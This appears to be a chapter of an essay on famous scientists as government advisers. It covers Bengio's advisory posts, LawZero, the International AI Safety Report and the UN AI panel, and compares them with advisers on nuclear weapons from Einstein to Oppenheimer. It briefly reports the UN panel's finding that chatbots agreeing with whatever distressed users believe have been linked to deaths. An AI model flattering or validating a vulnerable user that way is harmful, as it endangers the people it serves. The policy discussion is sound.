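### Bengio as adviser and national champion

In March 2025 the government went beyond citing Bengio and made him chair of a new Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which would advise policymakers and the AI Safety Institute on the risks of AI and the rules that might reduce them. The members included Joëlle Pineau, who then led a research division at Meta, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who had worked on safety tests at the AI company Anthropic. Hemmadi reported that the government rebuilt its older Advisory Council on AI at the same time, with more executives from business. This put the people worried about AI and the people selling it in mostly separate groups, though Bengio and the research administrator Elissa Strome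 sat on both. By early 2026 Schaan was describing the safety group as a subcommittee of the council. He told Thériault who was on it but not what it had advised.

In June 2025 Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. Its researchers are building Scientist AI, a system with no memory or goals of its own that is meant to act as a check on other AI systems. The laboratory started with about US$30 million from donors and had raised more than US$35 million by the time it won a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

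Solomon then announced, on 19 February 2026, that the government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Five days earlier he and his German counterpart had signed a joint declaration on AI in Munich, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents as a framework for cooperation. On 16 September the two countries together committed up to C$300 million to the laboratory. LawZero (2026) itself wrote "up to", but some news reports dropped the words. The maximum is six times what the strategy adds to the AI Safety Institute, though part of the money is German.

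The size of this funding is the best evidence that ministers take Bengio's warnings seriously. They are funding his technical remedy but have not adopted his legal proposals. Bengio told the senators that research like LawZero's could make AI safe in itself but "doesn't solve the problem of abuse of power", for which he wants laws and treaties.

By funding LawZero, Canada also treats a critic as a national asset. The strategy puts LawZero in a box with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, in a chapter called "Scaling Canadian Champions". Officials write there that such safety research could lead the world if its developers scale it "commercially", which is odd because Bengio set up LawZero as a non-profit to escape commercial pressure. When the September money came, Solomon praised it for strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". Two governments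 are now paying for much of LawZero's growth, although it has said that its non-profit form insulates it from "market and government pressures", according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), from the technology news site BetaKit. In the strategy, officials changed "government" to "political".

Bengio therefore advises the government on AI safety while leading an organisation that the government funds to work on AI safety. When he urged the senators to invest in research and cited LawZero as an example, he did not mention the letter of intent from three weeks before. His interest was much easier to find than Fei-Fei Li's in World Labs, because Moodie had introduced him as LawZero's co-president and Solomon had announced the letter. He was still blunt about the government's abilities that day. The sums are now larger, but he speaks in public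 so often that outsiders can check whether he stays as blunt.

### Do the warnings slow adoption?

Some people in Canada's AI industry think the government should be less proud of the two men. Patriquin (2025), a columnist at the business news site The Logic, gathered their complaints in *They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*. The fullest came from Nicole Janssen, who co-founded AltaML, an AI consultancy in Edmonton, and serves with Bengio on the Advisory Council. She argues that frightening talk about AI, for which she mainly blames Hinton and Bengio, has left Canadians ill informed and made people and companies slower to use the technology.

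Of the critics Patriquin quotes, only Janssen connects the warnings to adoption step by step. She sells AI services, so she would gain from faster adoption, just as Bengio's laboratory gains when governments worry about safety. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, complained that Hinton and Bengio get too much attention and said other voices should lead on innovation. Benjamin Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators said that pessimists shouldn't work in technology, but he blamed the missed opportunities on poor strategies for owning and selling Canadian research.

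The column's only evidence is a survey by the accounting firm KPMG that ranks Canada near the bottom for AI training and literacy. Patriquin introduces it with the phrase "coincidence or not", and the survey supports little more than that. The government's strategy gives the rankings as 44th of 47 countries for training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. Only 24 percent of Canadians had received any training. Fear might make people less eager to sign up for a course, but a shortage of courses would also keep that number low.

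Other figures in the strategy fit Janssen's account badly. Statistics Canada found that 78 percent of the firms that had not adopted AI did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The officials attribute this to a failure to translate the technology into uses that companies recognise, "not resistance". Among ordinary Canadians, who hear the warnings on the news, 37 percent use AI, which puts the country 15th in the world. Small and medium-sized businesses lag further behind, at about 8 percent, against 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and 29 to 42 percent in the Nordic countries. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings reached those countries too. Canadians may pay more attention to their own laureates, or managers who dislike the subject may never learn what AI could do for them, but the column contains no data on either possibility.

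Janssen's argument has some support. Officials describe low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on adoption, so anyone who lowered trust would slow adoption. Hinton, at least, is trying to make people uneasy. He told the senators it was good that the public was nervous about jobs, because nervous voters would pressure politicians to stand up to the technology companies. But there is no evidence that the two men caused the distrust, rather than scams, deepfakes or the companies' own conduct.

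Even a proven effect on adoption would count against the warnings only if they were wrong or overblown. Patriquin also argues that they were, and this is his better argument. He was in the audience in April 2023 when Bengio said that chatbots could become as destructive as nuclear bombs within as little as two years. That has not happened. Bengio was describing a possibility, so this doesn't refute him, but it is fair for his audience to take into account the timeframe he gave.

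Bengio replied to the critics that scientists have a duty to "warn the public and policymakers if significant risks arise", and to help find solutions. He added that safety in advanced AI means trustworthiness and reliability, without which the industry cannot keep growing. Officials made the same argument in the strategy six months later. They wrote that trust "is not a brake on innovation" and that people will not adopt a technology they think will hurt them. If that is right, the way to get more businesses to use AI is to make it safer and show customers the proof. Bengio had asked the senators for a law that would make companies provide that proof.

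## What happens when governments appoint a famous scientist to lead an expert panel?

Bengio was free to ask Canada's senators for new laws, but he has led two international bodies whose reports must not contain policy recommendations. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government organised, and has co-chaired a United Nations panel on AI since March 2026. Members of both are supposed to tell governments what researchers know and leave the choices to politicians, a role close to Pielke's science arbiter.

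### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the report at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They wanted a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. Britain took on the work, and a minister appointed Bengio directly. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The chair has a lot of power. According to a UK government procurement notice from April 2025, Bengio decides the report's scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, and promotes the result to policymakers and the media. Officials wanted the writers to be accountable to him, so they paid for them through Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. The government gave Mila the £720,000 contract without competition, and the first reason it offered was Mila's "unique relationship" with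 Bengio (UK government, 2025).

More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Subject experts read the early drafts, and then a wider set of reviewers read a combined text. Some of these reviewers sat on an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Others were senior advisers, such as Hinton, Stuart Russell and the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan, or came from civil society and from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

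None of these reviewers can block a sentence. The countries' representatives gave "technical feedback only", and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Under the principles that accompany the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers should look for consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may record dissenting views. The report is "independent" in the sense that officials do not decide the wording, though civil servants from Britain's AI Security Institute work in the secretariat.

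The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, a rule that lets governments as far apart as China's and Ukraine's put their names beside it. But the choice of what to study is still partly political. For the second edition, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. This was sensible, because governments know least about the frontier and the UN panel could cover the rest. Even so, a minister who reads only this report will learn far more about biological weapons than about biased hiring software. As chair, Bengio has the last word on scope, so his own priorities could influence the report more through that choice than through any single finding.

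### What the United States withdrew

The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second. The second edition's list of nominating governments includes Britain, China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed at the time that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. The officials gave no reason. They may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international commitments, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a few weeks before.

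It is not clear what governments that declined to back the report were refusing. A government backs the report by nominating someone to comment on it, and the disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any supporting government. Backing therefore does not commit a state to the findings or to a policy. Similarly, when a scientist joins an advisory panel, outsiders tend to assume more agreement than joining implies.

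The second edition's text lost almost nothing when the United States withdrew. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write it, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. But the withdrawal made the report less useful in diplomacy. A negotiator who quotes the first edition to an American official can add that the official's own government took part in it, which isn't true of the second. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States was also the worst signatory to lose.

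Without knowing why the United States withdrew, we can't take its withdrawal as evidence that the writers were brave or that they were wrong. A withdrawal could be a good sign, because governments that cannot edit a text can only leave if they object to it, and if none ever left, readers might suspect the writers of avoiding anything that could offend.

Ministers who stayed also made use of the document. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that a shared understanding would build trust and "enable adoption". India's Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose country hosted the summit that showcased the report, called fair access to computing power and data essential. His statement is a policy position, and it appears at the front of a report whose body contains none.

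### How the UN chose forty experts

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. In the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and covers only civilian uses of AI. They allowed at most two members of the same nationality or employer, barred UN staff from serving, and asked for a balance of regions and of men and women.

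More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the whole list, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote, but now called the panel an "overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, citing a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The panel's Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, the country's largest bank.

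At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs' prizes also happen to cover both parts of credibility, expertise and honesty. Bengio's Turing Award is evidence that he understands AI, and Ressa's Peace Prize is some evidence that she is honest under pressure.

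Bengio has much less control at the UN than he had over the Safety Report. He did not choose his colleagues, and on 19 June he told the General Assembly how they divided the work (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The whole panel picked seven themes, from the science of AI to child safety, and members ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Everyone could read every draft and attend every meeting. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say, and a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each theme handled urgent decisions. The members met in person for three days in Madrid in April and otherwise online.

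The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, found that AI capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found that the United States held 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The report covers harms that are already happening, such as sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that agree with whatever a distressed user believes.

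### From evidence to message

When Guterres launched the panel's report, he told governments "Do not wait" and "The science is here" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. He was invoking the panel's science to support his own message, but fairly mildly, because the members had themselves warned about delay.

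The UN panel's warning was more one-sided than that of Bengio's other team, which wrote the Safety Report. Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". According to the Safety Report, governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The executive summary of the UN report mentions only the danger of waiting. Ressa mentioned both dangers to reporters, but Guterres's slogan mentions only one.

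At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations, according to the transcript from UN Transcripts. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to check new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and make the panel less able to supply evidence. He said that mixing truth with preferences damages the truth, and cited the disputes over the UN climate panel's summaries, which governments approve line by line. Ressa added that leaving out prescriptions made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

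The co-chairs found this rule hard to keep. Later in the same briefing, Ressa said that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, instead of policing individual posts. She presented this as a claim in the report, but it is a recommendation. She also said in a press release that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026). That is a judgement about how much risk to accept, the sort of preference that Bengio wanted to keep out.

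Some governments would have welcomed more of this. In June the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain concrete, actionable recommendations, although its members had helped write the mandate that rules them out.

On 6 and 7 July the co-chairs presented their findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states created by the same resolution. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues describe the meeting in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline, while the American speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and growth. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, and most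 other groups put safety first.

Some of the specialists who discussed the meeting with Brookings two weeks later thought the report had widened the UN's agenda beyond capacity to include safety and security. Others found the talks abstract. These anonymous impressions are weak evidence of influence, but a wider agenda is about as much as a report without recommendations could achieve in a week.

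### Is the panel independent?

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism the day after the Geneva meeting ended. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue that the panel is valuable only if it is independent of industry and governments, and that readers have to take its independence on trust. The panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or list individual members' interests. The critics say that this is not evidence of capture.

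Critics also object to how the panel handled disagreement and evidence. Its members are supposed to document both consensus and dispute, but the critics say they played down dispute by presenting a "broad consensus". The panel also warned that AI companies do much of their own safety testing, then relied heavily on figures from those companies or groups close to them. The critics think that the panel gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to harms from existing systems, and that this emphasis mirrors the research of some of its best-known members.

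The critics are half right about the panel's priorities. The executive summary describes present harms before catastrophe. Bengio's interests are easy to spot in the passages on losing control of AI, but Ressa's are as easy to spot in those on disinformation. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, in Tech Policy Press, also finds Bengio's concern with existential risk in the panel's definition of AI. This proves little, because the panel defines AI much as textbooks do, as machines that perceive, learn and act. Members probably chose their own groups and wrote about what they knew. That would support the critics' deeper complaint, because the topics would then reflect who was on the panel, and readers can't see a reasoned ranking of them.

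The critics are probably too pessimistic about governments. They could not tell whether states filter the text, but UN officials say that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. States can still influence the panel in other ways, because they supply most of its money and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms in 2027. Bengio promised the Assembly independence from every government, and in the same speech he asked delegates to pay for more meetings in person.

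The critics propose five remedies.

| What Tucker and colleagues propose | What readers had in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A published method for weighing evidence, ranking topics and settling disputes | Bengio's description of the working groups, with no threshold for "broad consensus" |
| Records of meetings, submissions and replies to outside experts | A count of the meetings: one in person and over 60 online |
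| Competing views side by side, with the degree of confidence in each | A general disclaimer and a section on gaps in the evidence |
| Public declarations from every member, donors' amounts and conditions, and a committee with rules on stepping aside | Four donors' names. Members declare their interests to the UN, not to readers |
| Pooled funding and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat | Voluntary donations. The editors answer to the panel on content, but the UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat |

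Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN body that first recommended creating the panel, and the website that carried the article disclosed that it too had received Omidyar money. Both disclosures fit in one short paragraph, which suggests that publishing the interests of 40 members would not be a great burden.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Tony Oweke negotiated over AI at the UN on behalf of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published three weeks before the report, he traces the panel's troubles to its founding resolution. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so out of "political expediency" they passed a vague text that did not cover how the panel should make its own rules.

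The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that settles conflict-of-interest policies, drafting and approval. On the AI panel, Oweke writes, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both devise the rules on these matters and administer them. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over administration and more say over nominations, but richer countries refused. According to Oweke, states also didn't want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, but the office coordinates it anyway.

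Oweke's other worry is that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. He doesn't name them, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution's limit of two members per employer didn't prevent this because it doesn't limit members from the industry as a whole. The figure of four also slightly understates the panel's industry ties, because other members have links to companies elsewhere, including Sberbank and a Spanish quantum computing firm. People who work inside these companies know things that academics don't, so excluding them would have deprived the panel of that knowledge. It is more important to know whether a Meta employee helps to draft a passage on Meta's kind of product, and readers can't tell that from the published report.

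Ressa replied to Oweke by name when she addressed the Assembly in June. She agreed that the pull of governments and an industry-funded field was real, and said that the panel's members had felt it. "We have held the line and we will keep holding it," she told delegates, adding that this was why they could trust the report. The EU's representative then asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest and how it would report its disagreements. The report came out twelve days later. Its passage on independence covers members' service in a personal capacity, their promise to take no instructions and the UN's general rules for experts, but not how the panel handles a conflict of interest.

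The safeguards may be better than they look. Peter Kahl reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that candidates' interests were assessed before nomination, with measures such as recusal where necessary. But in September, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A conflict of interest does not show that anyone distorted a finding, but it makes a general assurance about safeguards harder to accept.

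### The case for the design

The vagueness that Oweke criticizes also let the panel work quickly. The climate panel takes six or seven years to produce an assessment and the biodiversity panel about three. An AI report on that schedule would describe outdated systems. The AI panel's members finished their report within five months of their appointment, and no government could delay it because the text did not need a plenary's approval. Oweke himself thinks this freedom gives them wide latitude to set good rules, and he sees no other institution with the same reach.

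Rebecca Finlay, who had complained that Hinton and Bengio get too much attention in Canada, welcomed a panel that Bengio co-chairs. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she contrasts the panel with the G7 summit two weeks earlier, where heads of government met with technology executives. She points to aviation, where governments agreed on a shared framework in 1944 and accident rates later fell dramatically. The comparison is a little generous to the panel, because aviation's framework included binding standards. Her stronger point is that policymakers and citizens everywhere need an independent scientific foundation, so that a few powerful people don't set the terms in private. She also says that the science has to be open to scrutiny and revision, which is most of what the Umeå critics want. The United Nations also gives every member state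 the assessments at the same time, whatever its level of technology.

The members can still fix much of this. They plan briefs on the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules work. The next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

### What the chair's fame adds

A famous leader attracts attention to a panel's work. Reporters from Reuters, AFP and Al Jazeera asked questions at the launch of a preliminary report by a committee less than five months old, though Guterres would have drawn some of them anyway. A famous leader also helps with recruitment, since more than 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report.

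The chair's fame probably protects the writers as well. The British government had declared in a public notice that it could deliver the report only through Bengio's institute. After that, officials could hardly pressure him in private, because he could resign in public and they would have to explain why. An obscure professor with the same written powers would be easier to pressure. This may be the best argument for choosing an eminent chair, and it doesn't depend on the chair's knowledge of AI.

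The same dependence makes it harder to count how many experts agree. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw growing agreement on AI's risks, partly because the Safety Report and the UN report raise the same issues. But the two had the same chair, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who advised on the Safety Report, sit on the UN panel. California's working group also relied on the Safety Report, and its two lead authors, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, then helped write the Safety Report's second edition. A politician who cites all three as separate bodies reaching the same conclusion counts some people twice. The agreement is still evidence, since the UN panel's other 37 members were not among the Safety Report's writers or senior advisers, but it is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

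Kahl lists more of Bengio's posts, including a seat on an EU scientific panel and another on the advisory board of a British programme that funds research on AI alignment. LawZero won a grant of up to £697,756 from that programme. Asked about this in the House of Lords, a minister said that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer the part of the question about declared interests and recusals. Kahl objects that each institution checks its own appointment and none has to show that it considered the others, though he does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing. He also notes that the British announcement of Bengio's role cited his place on a UN advisory board as a credential, and he suggests Merton's Matthew effect as one explanation for the number of appointments. Each government may also have chosen Bengio after its own fresh assessment, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation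 is right.

A famous chair can also make a finding sound firmer than the panel's method justifies. Ressa told reporters on camera that the UN report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. But according to a disclaimer in small print on page 6 of the report, "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Some sentences may therefore go further than some members would, in which case the report is not a minimum on which they all agreed.

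## What happened to the scientists who advised governments on nuclear weapons?

The UN panel published its disclaimer with its findings, so anyone can read both. The physicists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons mostly wrote secret reports, and officials chose what the public would hear about them. The government has since released many of these reports, so readers can compare what the scientists wrote with how officials used it.

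### Einstein's signature, 1939

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, wanted to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Few people in Washington had heard of him, so he and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, went to Albert Einstein, the most famous scientist in the world. Einstein dictated a short draft in German, according to *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015). Szilard turned it into a short letter and a long one. Einstein signed both but preferred the long one.

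No official had asked for this advice. Einstein (1939) begins the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* by crediting the work to Enrico Fermi and Szilard and saying that he had read it in manuscript. He was well able to judge their physics, but they needed him for his fame.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, did not deliver Einstein's letter until 11 October, ten weeks after Einstein signed it and nearly six weeks after Germany invaded Poland. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee, which approved $6,000 for supplies such as graphite. Henry Stimson, who ran the War Department from 1940, recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that he first had to deal with atomic energy in the autumn of 1941. By then British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and their conclusion probably influenced officials more than Einstein's name had. His signature got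 the physicists a hearing and a little money, but the government did not commit itself to building the bomb until two years later.

Einstein took no part in building the bomb, but he held himself fully responsible for his letter to Roosevelt. *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reports that he called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life.

### Two groups of physicists, June 1945

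By 1945 the government employed most of the leading physicists in the country, and Stimson used their reputations to protect the project. In March an official who had heard rumours of extravagance suggested to Roosevelt that some outside scientists should check the work. Stimson thought this "rather silly" and gave the president a list of the project's scientists, including "four Nobel Prize men". The list was fair evidence that the project was in good hands, but it was not the outside check the official had suggested.

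In May Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic weapons. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory. At a joint meeting on 31 May Stimson urged everyone to speak freely on any scientific or political question. The next day the committee unanimously recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a military plant surrounded by houses. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy, later decided that Japan should be warned.

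Compton told his staff in Chicago about these conclusions, and some of them objected. Seven scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June. They warned that if the United States used the bomb first, it would "sacrifice public support throughout the world" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, 2020), start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control such weapons. They wanted a demonstration first. They claimed no authority on national policy, but felt a duty to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of the danger.

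The Franck Report correctly predicted that other countries would have nuclear bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one in four. That doesn't prove that demonstrating the bomb would have prevented an arms race, since Soviet scientists were already working on their own. The report had almost no chance of changing the decision to use the bomb. Compton sent it on with a critical note, and according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Stimson probably never saw it. Censors cut some passages before the report was published in 1946.

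The Scientific Panel gave its own answer on 16 June, when the committee had already made its recommendation. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, made three points in a little over a page:

- The United States should first tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about its progress and invite suggestions for cooperation.
- Scientists on the project disagreed, but the four could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".
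- They had thought about these matters more than most citizens, but had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems.

The second point depends on knowledge that the four scientists disclaimed in the third. Physicists could estimate whether a demonstration bomb would explode, but whether Japan's leaders would surrender after watching one was a question about Japanese politics. Oppenheimer later testified that the four had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan. They were honest about the limits of their expertise but answered the question anyway.

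### How the panel's advice became a justification

Criticism of the bombings grew in 1946 and worried James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard who had sat on the Interim Committee. He proposed a reply, which became Stimson's article in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, McGeorge Bundy wrote most of it and Conant helped edit the draft. Major newspapers and magazines reprinted the article.

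Stimson quoted the panel's second and third points in full, adding italics to the second, but left out the first. Readers of *Harper's* therefore did not learn that the panel had wanted the government to consult its allies, or that the government had mostly not done so. In July, Truman had told Stalin only that he had a new weapon of unusual force.

Stimson printed the panel's disclaimer, but the press gave it less attention. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* introduced the panel's famous sentence with "The scientists agreed", although the panel had written that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous". More than seventy years later, the *Bulletin*'s headline was misleading in the other direction, because the four scientists who recommended military use were at least as prominent as Franck's group.

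Stimson also wrote that he had reached his conclusions independently, and that he had described the advisers' work at length to show that "we sought the best advice that we could find". This is very close to what Boswell calls legitimizing use. Readers could correctly infer from the physicists' names that careful people had made the decision, but many took the names as proof that it was right. The project's official history, published six days after Hiroshima, had stressed that the questions raised by the bomb were "not technical", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*.

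### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme, had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon would destroy an area of 100 square miles or more, according to the commission's memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

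All eight members present opposed a crash programme, partly for technical reasons. Nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work, and trying to build it would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs, which could already deter the Soviet Union. The committee wanted more atomic bombs, in greater variety. Unlike the 1945 panel, the members also made moral arguments without apology. Six of them wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi went further in the General Advisory Committee (1949) report, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to tell the public and the world that it was wrong to begin developing it.

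The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, was sympathetic, but Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go on. The technical doubts faded after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, which the United States tested the next year. People still disagree about the moral and strategic arguments, which did not depend on the bomb being hard to build. Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee was basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as weakness. The public could not weigh the committee's arguments in 1950 because its report stayed secret until 1974.

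Four years after Truman's decision, the commission used the advice against Oppenheimer. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb. In the spring of 1954 a board held a four-week closed hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. The majority in the 1949 report had written that a super bomb "should never be produced", and the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked Oppenheimer whether that statement opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer answered, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

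Rabi thought the proceeding was unnecessary. He testified that the commission could have just stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him", according to the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The clearance was about to expire, but the commission revoked it, citing "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character. *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022) reports that the commission did not question his loyalty or accuse him of mishandling secrets.

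Oppenheimer's advice was probably not enough on its own to ruin him. Fermi and Rabi had used stronger words in 1949, and Lee DuBridge, who signed the same annex as Oppenheimer, later became President Nixon's science adviser. But Oppenheimer also had many communist friends and relatives in the 1930s, and he had admitted lying to security officers during the war. His advice gave powerful people a reason to use this past against him.

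In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She found that the commission had broken its own regulations, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022). She also concluded that its leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons. One of the commission's lawyers had concluded years earlier that "the system failed". In *Oppenheimer*, Wellerstein (2022) describes the physicist as "vacated but not vindicated", since an order about a faulty procedure does not settle what a fair board would have decided.

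### The president's scientists, 1957 to 1973

President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The President's Science Advisory Committee had eighteen members, who met two days a month. Its job was to check the sometimes self-serving proposals of government agencies, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to a book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. In its early years the committee kept its disputes with the military over weapons entirely secret.

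The argument over missile defence changed that. In 1967 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, brought all the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. Everyone except the serving research director, John Foster, opposed building a missile defence system. That September McNamara announced a "light" system against China. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts that he named seven of these men and told the public they had unanimously opposed a heavy system against the Soviet Union. He did not say that six of them had also opposed the light one.

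Nixon's officials were less careful. When senators asked David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, in 1969 which independent scientists he had consulted on Safeguard, the new version of the system, he named Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the system was unwise. The Pentagon also said it had consulted the Science Advisory Committee, but it had done so three days after Nixon announced his decision.

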